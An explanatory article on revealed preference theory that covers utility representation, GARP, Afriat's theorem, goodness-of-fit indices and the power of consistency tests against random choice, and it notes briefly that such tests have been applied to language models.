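# What fitting a utility model to choice data can and cannot show about an agent

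## Choice data, utility functions and goodness of fit

A utility model assigns a number to each option an agent might choose and predicts that the agent will choose the option with the higher number, or choose it more often. Economists fit such models to shoppers' purchases, psychologists to laboratory subjects' choices, and transport planners to commuters' trips. More recently, researchers have fitted them to language models' answers. Fitting a model means searching for the numbers that best reproduce the recorded choices. When the model fits well, it is natural to read those numbers as a description of what the agent wants.

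Support for that reading depends on whether some utility function fits the choices, whether it is the only one that fits, and whether it corresponds to anything the agent pursues. Two models with very different utility values can both reproduce every recorded choice, and either may do so without describing anything the agent pursues.

### From a ranking to numbers

An option is anything an agent might choose, such as a drink, a basket of groceries or a bet. A menu is the set of options open to the agent on one occasion, and a pairwise choice is a choice from a menu of two. Economists posit a preference relation behind these choices. The relation holds between two options when the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. If she ranks coffee at least as high as tea but not tea as high as coffee, she strictly prefers coffee. If she ranks each at least as high as the other, she is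 indifferent.

Economists usually require this relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if the agent can compare any two options, meaning that she ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z.

Suppose an agent chooses from six menus, one for each pair of four drinks. She picks coffee over tea, juice and water, tea over juice and water, and juice over water, so her ranking is coffee, tea, juice, water. If we score each drink by how many of the four, including itself, she ranks no higher than it, coffee gets 4, tea 3, juice 2 and water 1. These scores are a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options.

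The counting works because the preferences are transitive. Every option ranked no higher than tea is also ranked no higher than coffee, so coffee's count includes everything in tea's. It also includes coffee itself, which tea's does not, so coffee's count is higher. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, states the general result: on a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. A cycle shows why transitivity is needed. If the agent had picked coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, no utility function could represent those choices, because coffee's number would have to be larger than itself.

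The counts have no special standing, though. Here are two other sets of numbers for the same agent:

| Drink | Count | Count squared | Arbitrary numbers in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Tea | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Juice | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | −50 |

Every column yields the same six choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, pictures an agent who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows. The rows can be given any numbers that increase from bottom to top. In the first column, coffee is as far above tea as juice is above water; in the last, the first gap is 997 and the second is 52.9. Neither comparison describes the agent, because only the order of the numbers carries information. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal.

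On a cardinal utility scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful, as well as their order. Constructing one takes richer data than an ordinal scale does, usually choices among gambles. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, works through the method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944. Suppose someone is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $500 with probability 0.4 and $1,000 with probability 0.6. If she values gambles by their expected utility (the average of the payoffs' utilities, weighted by probability), then u($600) = 0.4 × u($500) + 0.6 × u($1,000). If u($500) is set to 0 and u($1,000) to 1, then u($600) is 0.6. The two fixed values are as arbitrary as the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but once an analyst has chosen them, the person's choices determine the other utilities.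 This method depends on the assumption that she values gambles by their expected utility, which an ordinal scale does not require.

Real agents may fail to meet even the ordinal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step but still strictly prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest, which violates transitivity. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector with cyclic preferences who is willing to pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers could keep trading round the cycle forever, paying each time. This argument is about how a sensible agent ought to choose, so it doesn't show that any particular agent's preferences are transitive.

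Whether choices fit a utility function also depends on what counts as one option. Coffee at breakfast and coffee after mowing the lawn are different things to most people, and Hausman follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in holding that the description of an option must include everything that matters to the agent. But detailed enough descriptions can remove any cycle. The agent who picks coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee has a consistent ranking if coffee is split into "coffee when the alternative is tea", which goes at the top, and "coffee when the alternative is juice", which goes at the bottom. An analyst who may redraw the options after seeing the choices can always find a utility function, so the choices can fail the test only if the descriptions are fixed beforehand or some principle limits which differences count.

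### Kinds of choice data

The drinker above chose once from each menu. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry collected one-off choices of this sort from 31 second-graders, 42 sixth-graders and 55 undergraduates. Each subject received 11 menus, each listing three to seven bundles of potato-chip bags and juice boxes, and circled a favourite on every menu. After the subjects had a chance to revise their answers, the experimenters picked one menu and handed over the bundle circled on it. Because any menu could be picked, the subjects had a reason to answer all of them honestly.

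People asked the same question many times often give different answers. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone based a method on this variation. A subject repeatedly shown the same two lights sometimes judges one brighter and sometimes the other, and Thurstone ranked the lights by how often each was judged brighter. Repeated choices yield frequencies, such as coffee over tea in eight trials out of ten. No single fixed ranking without ties can produce such a split. Random utility models account for it by letting the utilities vary from one choice to the next.

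The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee applied Thurstone's idea to money. In 1949 they offered ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen repeated bets at poker dice, in which a subject either won a stated sum or lost five cents. They called a subject indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. If the chance of winning is one in six, and the utility of no change is set at 0 and that of losing five cents at −1, indifference means that (1/6) × u(prize) − 5/6 = 0, so the prize has a utility of 5. They joined seven such points with straight lines to draw each man's utility curve, except for one student who chose too erratically for any curve to describe him. The students' curves tended to show risk aversion, and the guardsmen's tended to show risk seeking.

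Mosteller and Nogee used real coins because of an earlier objection to hypothetical choices. Thurstone had asked a subject to choose among imaginary goods, and in 1942 Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". Economists now speak of revealed preference when they infer a ranking from what someone chose while the alternatives were available, and of stated preference when they rely on what someone reports she would choose. A respondent loses nothing by stating her preference wrongly. Revealed preference is limited in a different way, because it covers only the menus the agent has actually faced. Moscati notes that economists mostly hold that experiments need monetary incentives, and psychologists mostly do not. However, the economist Daniel McFadden, writing in Access Magazine, credits well-structured hypothetical questions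 with much better forecasts of the demand for new products.

### Measuring the fit

Goodness of fit is how closely a model reproduces the observed choices, and it can be measured in several ways. In-sample fit is measured only on the choices used to fit the model. A close in-sample fit is easy to achieve if the model has enough free parameters. For example, a list of what the agent picked from each menu reproduces all the data but gives no prediction for a menu that is not on the list.

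Analysts therefore hold some choices back when fitting the model. Held-out accuracy is the share of these that the model predicts correctly. In the drinks example, suppose the analyst sees only coffee chosen over tea, tea over juice and juice over water. Every utility function that fits those three choices also ranks coffee above juice, coffee above water and tea above water. Random guessing would get all three of these predictions about unseen menus right one time in eight.

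Accuracy treats a prediction of 51 per cent and one of 99 per cent alike. Likelihood, the probability a model gives to the whole run of observed choices, distinguishes between them. For the subject who picked coffee over tea in eight trials out of ten, a model that treats the trials as independent and puts the chance of coffee at 0.8 on each gives her exact sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If the model puts the chance at 0.51 instead, the probability is about 0.0011. Both models predict coffee on every trial and so score eight out of ten on accuracy, but the first has about six times the likelihood. A model that predicts coffee with certainty has a likelihood of zero, because it rules out the two choices of tea.

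In an early held-out test, Mosteller and Nogee used the utility curves from the simple bets to predict whether the same men would accept more complicated ones, with two hands to beat and two prizes. They concluded that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Supporters of expected utility found this somewhat reassuring, while critics called the results inconclusive.

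The psychologist Ward Edwards found a deeper problem, which is that bettors do not take probabilities at face value. Earlier studies had suggested that they overrate long shots. If a subject treats a one-in-six chance as if it were one in four, the prize that leaves him indifferent has a utility of 3, but Mosteller and Nogee would have recorded it as 5. He would make the same choices if he judged the odds correctly and the utility were 5. The experimenters therefore could not infer his utilities without knowing how he judged the odds, and they could not have learned this just from predicting a new bet well.

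In the early 1970s McFadden and his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco, fitted a utility model to their individual trips, and forecast the use of BART, a rail system then still under construction. They predicted that it would carry 6.3 per cent of journeys to work, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The true figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. This was a demanding held-out test, because nobody in the sample had yet used BART. But McFadden adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. The model therefore got some of the travellers' preferences wrong even though its forecast of total use was accurate.

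### What the numbers were meant to describe

Utility originally meant a feeling. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that man aims at happiness in everything he does, and McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, traces how economists later dropped the feeling and kept utility only as an index of order. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory of the consumer showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to rebuild the theory on observable choices alone. It is disputed whether he meant to abandon utility altogether. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about the middle of that year Samuelson advocated ordinal utility and did not want to eliminate it. Economists kept using utility in any case. In 1967 Sydney Afriat established exactly which records of purchases a well-behaved utility function can produce,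 and Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the many extensions of his result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Utility functions that summarised purchases also came to be treated as descriptions of what buyers want, since recovering utility from demand became, in McFadden's account, the standard way to measure how well off consumers are.

Those two uses need different support. If a utility function is shorthand for consistent choice, a good fit is all the support it needs. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer came close to this view in 2008, when they wrote that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman thinks economists cannot work that way, because preferences are states of mind that cause choices only in combination with beliefs. His example is Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead.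 She is only drugged, so eloping with her is still one of his options. Someone who inferred his preference from his choice alone would wrongly conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet.

A defender can reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics, defined by choice, and that Romeo did prefer death in this sense. Hausman answers that economists do not keep to this definition. Shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency, because Hillary Clinton had proposed to close such prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to cite investors' beliefs about the prisons' future and their preference for higher returns, even though no investor ever chose "higher returns" from a set of options.

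## When a set of choices can be rationalized by a utility function

Recorded choices are rationalizable if some utility function would produce them exactly. An analyst can check this without settling whether preferences are states of mind. Exact tests exist for pairwise choices and for purchases, and neither requires the analyst to guess a formula for the utility function.

### Pairwise choices

Suppose an agent has chosen between some of the pairs in a finite set of options. A strict ranking, meaning one without ties, fits these choices if and only if they contain no cycle. The earlier example of coffee, tea and juice showed why no utility function fits a cycle.

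Cycles are also the only obstacle. To build a ranking from choices without cycles, we start at any option, move to one the agent chose over it, then to one she chose over that, and so on. We never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that she never passed over. We put that option at the top of the ranking, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. If she chose x over y, we can't set y aside while x remains, so the ranking agrees with every choice.

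When the analyst has seen a choice from every pair of options, it is enough to check each set of three for cycles. Suppose there is a cycle of four: the agent chose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over a. If the agent also chose c over a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If the agent chose a over c, then a, c and d form one. The same reasoning reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. When some pairs are missing, checking sets of three is not enough, because a cycle of four may contain no cycle of three.

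Menus can also hold more than two options, and an agent may find several of them acceptable. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a condition for this case that Marcel Richter published in 1966. It links x to y whenever the agent chose x while y was available. There is a ranking that makes her acceptable options exactly the best ones on each menu if and only if no chain of links that returns to its starting option contains a step where she chose one option and rejected the next.

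### Purchases on a budget

A shopper's menu contains every basket she can afford, including baskets that differ by only a gram. A shopper who is indifferent among all baskets might buy any of them, so purchases can test whether she maximizes utility only if the analyst restricts the utility function. Economists usually require the function to be continuous and increasing, so that more of every good is better, and call such a function well-behaved.

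Suppose a shopper spends $36 on coffee and tea in each of two weeks. Coffee costs $2 an ounce and tea $1 in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2. In week 2 she buys 6 ounces of coffee and 15 of tea. The table gives the cost of that basket and of three baskets she might have bought in week 1. The numbers extend an example from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024), with the quantities tripled to avoid fractions.

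| Basket | Coffee (oz) | Tea (oz) | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in week 2 | 6 | 15 | $27 | $36 |
| Week 1, first case | 11 | 14 | $36 | $39 |
| Week 1, second case | 15 | 6 | $36 | $27 |
| Week 1, third case | 12 | 12 | $36 | $36 |

A purchase directly reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every basket that would have cost no more at the same prices. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less, because the shopper could then have bought that basket and a little more of everything. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these preferences that contains a strict step. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) introduced the name.

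In the first case the shopper buys 11 ounces of coffee and 14 of tea in week 1. The other basket would have cost her only $27, so she reveals a strict preference for 11 and 14. In week 2 that basket costs $39, which she cannot afford, so her second purchase reveals nothing against it. There is no cycle, and she passes. (How much a pass is worth depends on how often random choices would pass too.)

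In the second case, she buys 15 ounces of coffee and 6 of tea in week 1, when coffee is more expensive, and then buys mostly tea when tea is more expensive. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost her $9 less. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, so she fails the test.

With longer records, an analyst must also check chains of revealed preferences. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes how to list the direct revealed preferences, join them into chains, and see whether any chain leads from one basket to a second that was bought when the first would have cost less. With only two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough.

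A GARP violation does not always rule out utility maximization if goods come in whole units. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper has $3. She buys the first good when it costs $3 and the second costs $2, then buys the second when the prices swap. This violates GARP, but she can afford only one item each time, so a utility function that counts items fits both purchases. Each time, though, she pays $1 more than the other item costs. If she could have spent that dollar on a divisible good she values, a utility maximizer in her place would have bought the cheaper item, and the choices would have satisfied GARP.

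### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse: if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing utility function rationalizes it. So if the purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of them can rule out utility maximization.

The proof also supplies the function. Write pₜ for the prices at purchase t, xₜ for the basket bought, and pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices. The analyst looks for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

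uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar would have been worth to the shopper at that moment. These inequalities have a solution exactly when the record satisfies GARP. Because they are linear in the unknowns, a computer can find a solution by linear programming, a standard method for such systems.

In the first case, the week 2 basket cost $9 less than the week 1 basket at week 1 prices, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 9λ₁. At week 2 prices, the week 1 basket cost $3 more than the week 2 basket, so u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. One solution is u₁ = 9, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 3. In the second case, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 9λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 9λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −9(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

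From a solution, the analyst defines the utility of any basket x as the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). For c ounces of coffee and t of tea, the solution above gives

U(c, t) = the smaller of 2c + t − 27 and 3c + 6t − 108.

The first expression comes from week 1 and the second from week 2. In each week, the shopper bought a basket with the highest utility she could afford. Every basket she could afford in week 1 satisfies 2c + t ≤ 36, so its utility is at most 9, and the basket she bought has utility 9. Every basket she could afford in week 2 satisfies c + 2t ≤ 36, so its utility is at most 0, and the basket she bought has utility 0.

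The agent in this procedure need not be a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to radars, with a drone's movements in place of prices and the radar's responses in place of purchases.

### What passing leaves open

Afriat's inequalities usually have many solutions. For the same two purchases, u₁ = 18, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 6 also work, and they give

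V(c, t) = the smaller of 2c + t − 18 and 6c + 12t − 216.

U and V both fit the shopper's record perfectly, but they rank some baskets differently, so V is not just U on a different scale. U assigns 3 to a basket of 13 ounces of coffee and 12 of tea, and 0 to a basket of 5 ounces of coffee and 17 of tea, which implies that she prefers the first. V assigns them 6 and 9, which implies that she prefers the second.

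They do rank the basket she bought in week 1 above the one she bought in week 2, as every other function that fits must. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule: one purchased basket is revealed preferred to another, directly or through a chain, exactly when every fitting utility function ranks it at least as high. (The functions must satisfy a mild condition, that some slightly different basket is always better.) The revealed preferences are therefore the only rankings of purchased baskets that all fitting functions share, and any further ranking comes from the analyst's choice of solution.

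That common part can still yield sharp predictions. Suppose that in week 3 both drinks cost $1 an ounce and the shopper has $25 and will spend all of it. Her week 1 basket would cost exactly $25, so she could buy it again. If she buys less than 11 ounces of coffee, her new basket would have been cheaper in week 1 than the one she chose then, which makes a strict cycle. If she buys 14 ounces or more, she could have afforded the new basket in week 2, when she chose 6 and 15. That basket now costs only $21, so this also makes a strict cycle. GARP therefore requires her to buy at least 11 ounces of coffee and less than 14, out of a possible 25. Crawford and De Rock note that further observations narrow such ranges, just as they narrow the bounds on the shopper's indifference curves.

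The constructed function U is also concave, meaning that a mixture halfway between any two baskets has at least the average of their utilities. U is concave because it is the smallest of several linear expressions, and Afriat's construction always has this form. So whenever any increasing utility function fits purchases at fixed prices per ounce, a concave one fits too, and passing the test is no evidence that the shopper's own utility is concave.

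For example, imagine a shopper whose utility from c ounces of coffee and t ounces of tea is c² + t². She dislikes mixtures and spends her whole budget on whichever drink is cheaper. Each of her purchases also maximizes c + t, which is concave. But the two functions predict different choices between 7 ounces of each drink and 12 ounces of coffee. Her own function gives 98 for the mixture and 144 for the coffee, so she takes the coffee. The function c + t gives 14 for the mixture and 12 for the coffee, so it predicts that she takes the mixture.

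Concavity becomes testable when the price per ounce varies with the amount bought, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain. Suppose prices rise with quantity so that a shopper's budget allows 12 ounces of either coffee or tea, at the same cost, or 7 ounces of each for less. If she faces this budget twice and buys 12 ounces of coffee the first time and 12 ounces of tea the second, her choices satisfy GARP. But an increasing concave utility function would rank 6 ounces of each at least as high as the lower-ranked of her two purchases, and 7 ounces of each higher still, so no such function can rationalize both choices.

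### Measures of near-consistency

Real records often fail GARP, and failure alone doesn't show whether the choices were slightly or wildly inconsistent, so economists measure how far a record is from passing. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index, which counts a rejected basket as an alternative only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and the index is the highest value of e below which no strict cycle remains. In the second case above, the shopper spent $36 each time and each rejected basket cost $27. Neither basket counts if e is below 0.75, and the choices form a strict cycle if e is above 0.75, so the index is 0.75. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1. Experimenters have reported the index for human subjects, and *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports it for a language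 model.

Many empirical papers interpret a Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) of 0.8 as a waste of 20 per cent of income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that a shopper wastes money only if she could have reached some goal for less, and no utility function fits her choices to define that goal. Her goal may have been to own the baskets she bought, but then the waste need not be 20 per cent. In his example, a shopper spends $1 in each of two periods and has a CCEI of 0.8. She would have paid $1.30 instead of $2 if she had bought each basket in the other period, a saving of 35 per cent.

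Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully. A score of 0.8 implies that, whichever well-behaved utility function the analyst attributes to the shopper, she could have had the same utility for about 20 per cent less on at least one purchase. Under at least one such function, she could not have saved materially more than that on any purchase. Echenique recommends this wording, which describes her worst purchase, not her total spending.

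Because the index depends on the worst violation, very different agents can get the same score. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of preferences. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates, but both score 0.8.

Three other indices use more of the record:

- Varian's index gives each purchase its own efficiency level and combines the shortfalls into one number. If the analyst averages them, the second case above scores 0.125, because lowering the level for one of the two purchases to just under 0.75 is enough to break the cycle.
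- The Houtman-Maks index is the smallest number of purchases that the analyst must discard before the rest satisfy GARP. It separates Alice from Bob, since she needs to lose one purchase and he needs to lose five.
- The Swaps index adds up how much of each budget a utility function ranks above the basket bought, and then looks for the function that makes this total smallest. For pairwise choices, this amounts to counting the choices that the best strict ranking gets wrong.

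Afriat's index is popular in large part because it is easy to compute. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), no known algorithm is guaranteed to compute either the Varian or the Houtman-Maks index in time that grows only polynomially with the number of observations.

### Accuracy against continuity

Chen and colleagues prove that no index for well-behaved utility functions is both accurate and continuous, although an analyst would like it to be both. An index is accurate if it shows a perfect fit exactly when the record is rationalizable, and continuous if tiny changes in the purchases cannot produce large changes in the score.

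The third case in the table shows why. Suppose that in week 1 the shopper buys 12 − 1/n ounces of coffee and 12 + 2/n ounces of tea, where n is a positive whole number. When n = 1, she buys 11 ounces of coffee and 14 of tea, as in the first case. For every n, the basket costs $36 in week 1 but would cost $36 + 3/n in week 2, slightly more than she has. Her record therefore satisfies GARP, and an accurate index must show a perfect fit.

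As n grows, the basket approaches 12 ounces of each drink, which costs exactly $36 in week 2. She could have afforded that basket when she bought 6 and 15, so her second purchase reveals a weak preference for 6 and 15 over 12 and 12. Her first purchase reveals a strict preference the other way. GARP therefore fails at the limit, although it holds at every step before it. An accurate index has to jump at the limit, because a continuous one would wrongly indicate a perfect fit there.

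The Afriat, Varian and Swaps indices are continuous but inaccurate, meaning that they can give a perfect score to a record that fails the test. For example, Afriat's index is a perfect 1 for the shopper who buys 12 and 12. This happens only when arbitrarily small changes to the baskets would make the record pass. The Houtman-Maks index is accurate, but it jumps from no discarded purchases to one.

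An experiment can avoid exact ties of this kind by drawing prices at random. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), which proposes GARP as a check on AI systems, shows that with probability one, Afriat's index then equals 1 only when GARP holds. This result requires that prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, each choice depends only on its own budget, and the agent spends everything. But random prices don't remove the underlying conflict. Two shoppers whose baskets lie just on either side of 12 and 12 make almost identical choices, yet their Houtman-Maks indices still differ by a whole purchase. Chen and colleagues see no principled way to decide which kind of index is better.

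The conflict arises because the class of well-behaved functions is so broad. If the analyst considers only expected-utility functions with concave utility for money and known probabilities, the limit of a sequence of rationalizable records is always rationalizable, and an index can be both accurate and continuous.

### When no utility function fits best

When a record fails GARP, there may be no utility function that comes closest to fitting it. The shopper who buys 12 and 12 is an example, if we measure a function's misfit by the largest share of her spending that she could have saved at any one purchase without losing utility. A function that ranks 6 and 15 at least as high as 12 and 12 has a misfit of at least 25 per cent, because she could have had 6 and 15 for $27 in week 1. A function that ranks 12 and 12 higher can have a smaller misfit, but not zero. Because it is continuous, it also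 ranks some basket slightly smaller than 12 and 12 at least as high as 6 and 15, and that basket would have cost less than the $36 she spent in week 2. The misfit can be as close to zero as we like without reaching it, so there is always another function that fits better.

Chen and colleagues show that when a record fails GARP, there is usually no best-fitting well-behaved utility function. Under the Varian and Swaps measures, there is never one. Under Afriat's measure, one exists only for a rare set of failing records. Houtman-Maks is the exception, since an analyst can always find a function that fits the largest consistent group of purchases.

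Analysts often avoid the problem by considering only utility functions that share one formula and differ in a few parameters. This can give a definite answer, but the answer then depends on the formula they chose as well as on the shopper.

Chen and colleagues instead ask which rankings all sufficiently good fits share. They call one basket robustly preferred to another if there is a level of misfit at or below which every function ranks the first basket at least as high as the second. For the shopper who buys 12 and 12, every function with an Afriat misfit below 25 per cent ranks 12 and 12 above 6 and 15. She therefore robustly prefers 12 and 12, even though none of those functions fits best.

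The conclusion can depend on which index is used. Under Houtman-Maks, a function does as well as possible if it fits either one of her two purchases. Some of these functions rank 12 and 12 higher and others rank 6 and 15 higher, so neither basket is robustly preferred. In practice the difference may be smaller. Using supermarket records from American households, Chen and colleagues calculated how much more of other drinks would make up for a 25 per cent cut in soda. The Afriat, Varian and Houtman-Maks measures gave broadly similar amounts, and Varian's gave the narrowest bounds.

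## How often random choices would pass the same test

An agent who flips a coin for every choice will sometimes produce a perfectly consistent record. If random choices would pass a test most of the time, a pass is weak evidence that the agent has a stable ranking. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a specified alternative kind of behaviour, such as random choice. If random choices pass nine times out of ten, the test's power against them is 10 per cent.

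### Coin flips over pairs

Suppose an agent chooses once from each pair of three drinks, flipping a fair coin each time. The three choices can form eight equally likely patterns. Six match a ranking, one for each possible order of the drinks, and the other two are cycles. Random choices are therefore cyclic a quarter of the time.

In general, n options can stand in n! orders and form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so coin flips match some ranking with probability n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2). This falls very quickly:

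| Options | Pairs | Patterns that match a ranking | All patterns | Chance that coin flips pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | about 35 trillion | about 1 in 10 million |

These odds assume that the analyst sees a choice from every pair. Otherwise, the odds depend on which pairs she sees as well as how many. Comparisons that form no closed loop always pass, because no answers to them could make a cycle. For example, if she compared coffee with each of ten other drinks, every possible set of answers would fit a ranking. If she instead arranged ten drinks in a ring and compared each with its neighbours, only two of the 1,024 possible sets of answers would be cycles, so coin flips would pass 99.8 per cent of the time. If her ten comparisons covered every pair of five drinks, coin flips would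 pass only 11.7 per cent of the time.

Consistent choices across all 45 pairs of ten drinks would almost completely rule out coin flips, but not every other explanation. An agent who picks whichever drink comes first alphabetically will always pass the test, however many pairs the analyst adds.

### The randomly choosing shopper

For purchases, the usual rival to utility maximization is a consumer whom the economist Gary Becker described in 1962. She picks a basket at random from her budget line (the baskets that use up all her money), with each point on the line equally likely. Becker wanted to show that markets could look orderly without rational buyers. If many such shoppers have $36 each to spend on coffee and tea, they buy 9 ounces of coffee on average when it costs $2 an ounce and 18 ounces when it costs $1. Demand falls as the price rises, although none of them has a preference. In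 *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Moscati and Tubaro (2011) survey six later experiments that used this consumer as the alternative to utility maximization.

A random shopper would usually pass the two-week test from the previous section, in which coffee costs $2 an ounce and tea $1 and the prices then swap. A shopper with $36 violates GARP only if she buys more than 12 ounces of the more expensive drink in both weeks. She can afford at most 18 ounces of it, so a random shopper buys more than 12 a third of the time, and does so in both weeks one time in nine. The test therefore has a power of about 11 per cent, and the shopper who passed it in the first case gave little evidence that she was maximizing anything.

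More purchases make random choices more likely to fail the test. If the shopper faces each pair of prices five times, random choices fail with probability (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75 per cent. But they can fail only if the budgets cross. If she had enough money in week 2 to buy anything she could have afforded in week 1, with some left over, no pair of purchases could violate GARP.

The calculation soon becomes too hard to do by hand as records get longer and include more goods, so Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed a simulation. The analyst keeps the recorded prices and total spending, generates random purchases that use up each budget, and tests them for GARP. After many repetitions, the share of random records that fail is an estimate of the test's power. Bronars ran 200 simulations on American consumption data and found surprisingly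 high power. He used per-person figures, whose budgets cross more often than those in national totals. Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, counted only one crossing in a 41-year series of national totals.

### Comparing the pass rate with chance

The economist Reinhard Selten worked with a related quantity, the area of a theory, which is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. For GARP, the area is the share of possible spending choices that satisfy the axiom, given the budgets. This equals the chance that Becker's consumer passes, which is 8/9 in the two-week example.

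Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examined the measure r − a, where r is the hit rate, the share of observed subjects whose behaviour the theory allows, and a is the area. It is near 1 if almost all subjects pass a test that almost no random records would pass, and 0 if subjects pass exactly as often as random records would. Other researchers had used different formulas, including the ratio r/a. Suppose one theory allows 0.1 per cent of outcomes and covers 2 per cent of subjects, while another allows 10 per cent of outcomes and covers 90 per cent of subjects. The ratio is higher for the first theory (20 against 9), even though that theory is wrong about 98 per cent of subjects. The difference is higher for the second (0.8 against 0.019). Selten also gave axioms that single out the difference.

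Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied the measure to household purchases to learn whether a high pass rate was "a triumph for economic theory" or a warning that "almost anything goes". They found that the measure could radically change the assessment.

In an experiment on generosity by James Andreoni and John Miller, subjects divided tokens between themselves and a stranger at varying rates of exchange. Of the 142 subjects who made eight decisions, 91 per cent satisfied GARP, and of the 34 who made eleven, 85 per cent did. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, gives the Bronars power as 78.1 per cent for the first group's test and 94.7 per cent for the second's, so random choices would have passed about 22 per cent and 5 per cent of the time. Predictive success, the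 actual pass rate minus the random one, is therefore about 0.69 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. By this measure, utility maximization did better in the second group, even though a larger share of its subjects violated GARP.

### Why more goods make the test easier

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that random choices tend to satisfy GARP more often when there are more goods. In its illustration with two budgets and two goods, 40/49 of the possible records satisfy GARP, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises the share to about 0.95. With a fixed number of purchases, the share that fails shrinks at least exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that relative prices keep varying. It concerns large numbers of goods, so adding a single good need not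 raise the share.

Extending the two-week example to many drinks shows why. In week 2, half of the drinks fall to half their price and the rest double. A violation occurs only if the week 1 basket would cost no more in week 2 and the week 2 basket would have cost no more in week 1. If the shopper spreads her money equally across the drinks in week 1, the same basket costs 25 per cent more in week 2, because each dollar's worth of drinks now costs 50 cents in one half and $2 in the other. For the basket to cost no more in week 2, she must have spent at least two-thirds of her money on the drinks that later got cheaper.

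Random spending is that lopsided a third of the time with two drinks, but only about 6 per cent of the time with twenty, because ten drinks must then together take two-thirds of the money. The shopper violates GARP only if her spending is that lopsided in both weeks, which happens one time in 9 with two drinks, one in 15 with four, one in 48 with ten and one in 238 with twenty.

Crawford and Tian prove that every possible cycle contains at least one step that needs lopsided spending. They compare lopsided spending to getting nearly all heads when flipping many coins, which is far less common than getting about half heads. Another way to see this is that, as goods are added, the cost of a random shopper's basket at another week's prices gets close to the cost, at those same prices, of the basket she would have bought by splitting her money equally among the goods. A shopper who always splits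 her money equally satisfies GARP, since she maximizes the product of the quantities she buys.

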